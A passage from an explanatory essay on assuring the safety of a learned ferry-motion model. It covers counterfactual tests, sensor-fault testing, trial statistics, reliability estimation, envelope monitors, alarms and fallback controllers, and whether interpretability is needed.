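Removing the button from the data and retraining is safer still, because a model cannot use an input it doesn't have. The new model still needs testing, since another input may carry the same information, such as engine speed if captains always slow the engine before a turn.

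The developer can also retrain the original model with different seeds, the numbers that set the random starting point of training. If one of the resulting models uses the button and another does not, the training method does not prevent the leak. The next update could bring the leak back, even if the installed model does not have it.

### Does it respond correctly to the rudder?

The signs of the rudder importances for a single forecast cannot establish that the model turns the ferry the right way, because importances can have the wrong sign and one forecast covers only one situation. A claim based on these signs also has to name an output and a time. When the rudder goes to starboard, the water pushes the stern to port, so the whole ship shifts slightly to port before it turns. A correct model of sideways position should therefore give opposite signs early and late in the forecast.

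A better claim would be that more starboard rudder always increases the predicted rate of turn to starboard after five seconds. One counterexample within the envelope would disprove it. To look for one, the developer could run the model with and without a little extra rudder at every combination of five speeds, five wind strengths, four loads and seven rudder angles. That takes 1,400 forecasts, which a computer can produce quickly.

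The model could still fail between the tested values. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance and is safe at all but three of the evenly spaced test values. They recommend collecting more data around those three values to find out exactly when it fails.

These reruns test only the model. As the autopilot example showed, records made under automatic steering may not reveal how the rudder affects the ferry, so the crew also has to move the rudder deliberately at sea and compare the ferry's response with the model's forecast.

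A model that passes both tests can still be dangerous. At 4 metres per second, the model in our example predicts a turning radius of 40 metres, which means turning at 5.7 degrees per second. The real ferry turns at 4.6. The model gets the direction right but the rate about 25 per cent too high, and the ferry still hits the wall. The claim about direction is worth checking because a reversed rudder would be disastrous, but it cannot replace the 5-metre limit.

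### Does it depend on one fragile sensor?

Importances can give false comfort here. Suppose the ferry has two sensors, A and B, that both measure its rate of turn, and the model uses

rate = 0.5A + 0.5B

The sensors' equal importances don't mean that one can back up the other. If the ferry is turning at 4 degrees per second and sensor A sticks at zero, the model starts from a rate of 2, so it needs both sensors to be working. A large importance for one sensor isn't necessarily a problem if other equipment detects a fault in that sensor and switches to a spare.

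The developer should therefore test the model with realistic sensor faults. They can replay recorded approaches with a sensor stuck, missing, delayed or slowly drifting, and check whether the forecasts still meet the 5-metre limit. The claim fails if a fault that the ferry doesn't detect pushes the error over the limit.

If a model retrained without the sensor is just as accurate, the ferry doesn't need the sensor, and the developer could install the retrained model. But this result does not show that the original model would stay accurate if the sensor failed, because the original learned to rely on it.

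### Can investigators reconstruct an accident?

After a ferry collides, importances recalculated from its log may show that the rudder commands accounted for most of the predicted turn. But that would be true of almost any turn, including safe ones, so it hardly explains the accident.

A cause is something that, had it been different, would have changed the outcome. In our example, the model predicted 15 metres of clearance and the ferry ended up with none. Investigators can rerun the forecast with the ferry's true position, which accounts for 2 metres of the error, and with the measured current, which accounts for 3. The remaining 10 metres come from the predicted turning circle. If the ferry was carrying an unusually heavy load, they can retrain the model with records of similar loads and see whether the error shrinks. They also have to rerun the controller, because a corrected forecast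 might have led to the same command.

Developers can test, before any accident, the claim that stated importances let investigators identify a faulty component. An engineer secretly introduces faults into simulated voyages, such as a frozen sensor, a wrong load setting or a slow rudder motor, and gives the investigators only the saved data. If the investigators often blame the wrong component, the claim fails, however detailed their explanations are. Importances may still save time by suggesting which inputs to change first.

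### How many trials are enough?

A developer can estimate how often the model breaks its 5-metre limit without knowing anything about how it works. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, n has to be large enough that

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number required rises to about 4,740. Conformal prediction needed only 999 runs for the same failure rate, but its guarantee is an average over all the sets of runs the developer might have collected. For this particular ferry, 999 successful trials would give only 63 per cent confidence that the failure rate is that low.

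If the ferry makes 40 approaches a day, 3,000 approaches take 75 days. But approaches on the same day are not independent, and those made in a calm summer provide little evidence about winter. Retraining the model also restarts the count.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also too high if every failure ends in a collision, because at 40 approaches a day the ferry would have one collision every 25 days. Showing a rate of 1 in a million by trials alone would take about 3 million approaches, or 205 years. The alternative is to add a separate protective system. If it misses only 1 in 1,000 of the model's failures, the combined rate is 1 in a million, or one collision in about 68 years. Engineers calculate this with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If shallow water makes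 both systems fail, the real rate could be far higher.

The trials must also resemble normal use. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to include more than the usual share of difficult cases, which helps to find faults but distorts the measured failure rate. Suppose strong wind occurs in 1 per cent of normal approaches but in half of the tests, and the model fails in 2 per cent of strong-wind approaches and never otherwise. The overall failure rate would be 1 per cent in the tests but 0.02 per cent in normal use.

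Zhao and colleagues correct for this by dividing the possible inputs into small cells and calculating

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the share of real use that falls into cell i, λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell, and λ is the overall failure rate. They tried the method on a simple problem in which a program classifies points in a square. The ordinary test error was 1.8 per cent, while their estimate was 0.489 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.490 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence.

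That upper limit looks too low. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. The listed variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and an upper limit of about 0.9 per cent. Adding 1.96 times the variance instead gives the printed limit. Either the table lists standard deviations under the wrong name, or the limits are wrong. An assessor would have to find out which before relying on the method's confidence limits.

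### The underwater vehicle

Zhao and colleagues then applied their method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and docks in a cage. Its camera system must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. In their hazard study, they traced how misidentifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it is inspecting, and they used a fault tree to connect this error to failures elsewhere in the vehicle.

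The detector draws a box around each object. Its average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, was 0.917 when a box had to overlap the true one by at least 50 per cent, and 0.573 when the required overlap was 75 per cent. For the docking cage, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.34.

The reliability argument covers only whether the system names objects correctly. Zhao and colleagues leave the claims about locating and tracking objects for future work, although location appears from the scores to be the weaker function. A vehicle cannot dock safely if it misjudges where the cage is. They also set no safety target for the whole vehicle. They suggest comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but warn that there may not be enough records of how often people fail.

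The study is still a useful example for the ferry because it connects a hazard to a failure rate without explaining the network. Zhao and colleagues include interpretability in their argument only as a claim they don't develop. A dynamics model predicts numbers rather than categories, so its developer first has to define what counts as a failure, as the 5-metre limit does.

### Containing the errors that remain

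*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of how to contain a model's errors, in which a vessel without human control uses a neural network to avoid collisions. Barker and colleagues classify the network using the technical report TR 5469. They place it at Level A1 because it can make automatic decisions in a safety-related system. They also place it in Class 2, which is for AI that existing safety standards cannot fully cover but that developers can make acceptable with additional methods. They choose this class because the network does not keep learning at sea and radar backs up its cameras.

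Class 3 is for AI whose risks nobody yet knows how to reduce enough. Barker and colleagues advise against using it alone for safety. They suggest moving such a system into a lower class by narrowing its operating envelope, having a simpler system check its decisions, or adding a safe fallback. None of these measures requires an explanation of the network, although Barker and colleagues separately list guidance on showing that AI is explainable.

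The example contains no failure rates. Its detailed table covers the training data and includes a requirement for a minimum number of people to label the images, but doesn't specify the number. Barker and colleagues warn that AMLAS is not yet suited to the highest levels of assurance, so following it would not be enough for a large autonomous passenger ship.

On our ferry, an envelope monitor would check speed, wind, load and water depth, and prevent an approach from starting outside the limits. It should also check combinations, because the model's training data may not cover a fully loaded ferry in strong wind, even if each condition is within its own limit.

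An alarm can then compare the forecasts with the ferry's actual motion. Suppose it goes off when the heading differs from the forecast by 3 degrees. In the turn towards the wall, the model overestimates the rate of turn by about 1.1 degrees per second, so the alarm sounds after 2.6 seconds.

That is too late. If the ferry can slow down by 0.2 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. With 5 metres for the sensor and current and 5 more for the required clearance, it has to start braking 50 metres from the wall. It begins its turn at 55 metres, so the alarm has to sound within about 1.25 seconds of the turn starting.

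Slowing to 3 metres per second solves the problem. The stopping distance falls to 22.5 metres, so the ferry can start braking as late as 32.5 metres from the wall, about 7.5 seconds after the turn begins. The heading error now grows more slowly, but the alarm still sounds after 3.5 seconds. But the slower turn takes 26 seconds, so the developer has to go back and extend the 20-second horizon in the requirement. Returning to earlier stages like this is a normal part of AMLAS.

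When the alarm sounds, a simpler controller should take over and stop the ferry. It should not use the learned model or depend on a sensor that could have caused the bad forecast. Because this controller has only one task, the developer can verify it more easily. The developer can also measure the stopping distance directly at different speeds and loads. The crew should also test the switchover, since even a good fallback will not help if it takes five seconds to start.

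An alarm threshold set too low would cause needless emergency stops, which could injure standing passengers. The alarm also detects errors only after they begin. If the model is accurate in deep water but wrong close to the quay, the alarm will not sound until the ferry is near the quay.

### Is an explanation necessary at all?

The case against requiring explanations is that safety depends on what the ferry does. If its forecasts stay within 5 metres and the fallback stops the ferry when they don't, passengers are safe whether or not anyone understands the network. Changing something and observing the result also gave better evidence than reading the importances for each of the claims about signals, rudder, sensors and accidents. A developer with limited time might do better to run more trials and improve the fallback.

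Paterson and colleagues cite Rudin's argument that developers should build more interpretable models for high-stakes uses. Trials support claims only about conditions like those tested, and some dangerous conditions are too rare or too risky to test. Engineers normally deal with such conditions by reasoning from a known mechanism. They can predict that a heavier ferry will take longer to stop, for instance, because they know how force, mass and acceleration are related.

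*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives this view some support. It cites Dow's argument that we can measure a probability only if we know the possible outcomes and the structure that produces them, which we can learn from observation as well as logic. Relying on the 3,000 trials likewise requires assuming that whatever caused success or failure during testing will keep working in the same way. The paper also describes an earlier safety case for a simple learned function. The developers could make that case convincing because they could determine some properties of the model and its environment with high certainty.

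This is a good argument for understanding the mechanism, but importances do not necessarily provide that understanding. To predict from ReLiNet's importances how the ferry would behave with a heavier load, we would need to know how the model's coefficients change with load, and nobody can interpret the part of the model that determines this. A physical equation with a measured mass is more useful here, provided its other terms still hold at the new load.

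A safety case that relies on tests and containment still needs a mechanism, because the fallback has to work in conditions where the learned model fails, and some of those will be untested too. In those conditions, engineers have to calculate its stopping distance from physics, with a generous margin. A practical compromise may be to accept a learned model that is hard to explain, as long as engineers understand the system that stops the ferry. Before a ferry carrying a load heavier than any in the trials approaches a quay, the developer should calculate the new stopping distance and confirm it in open water.
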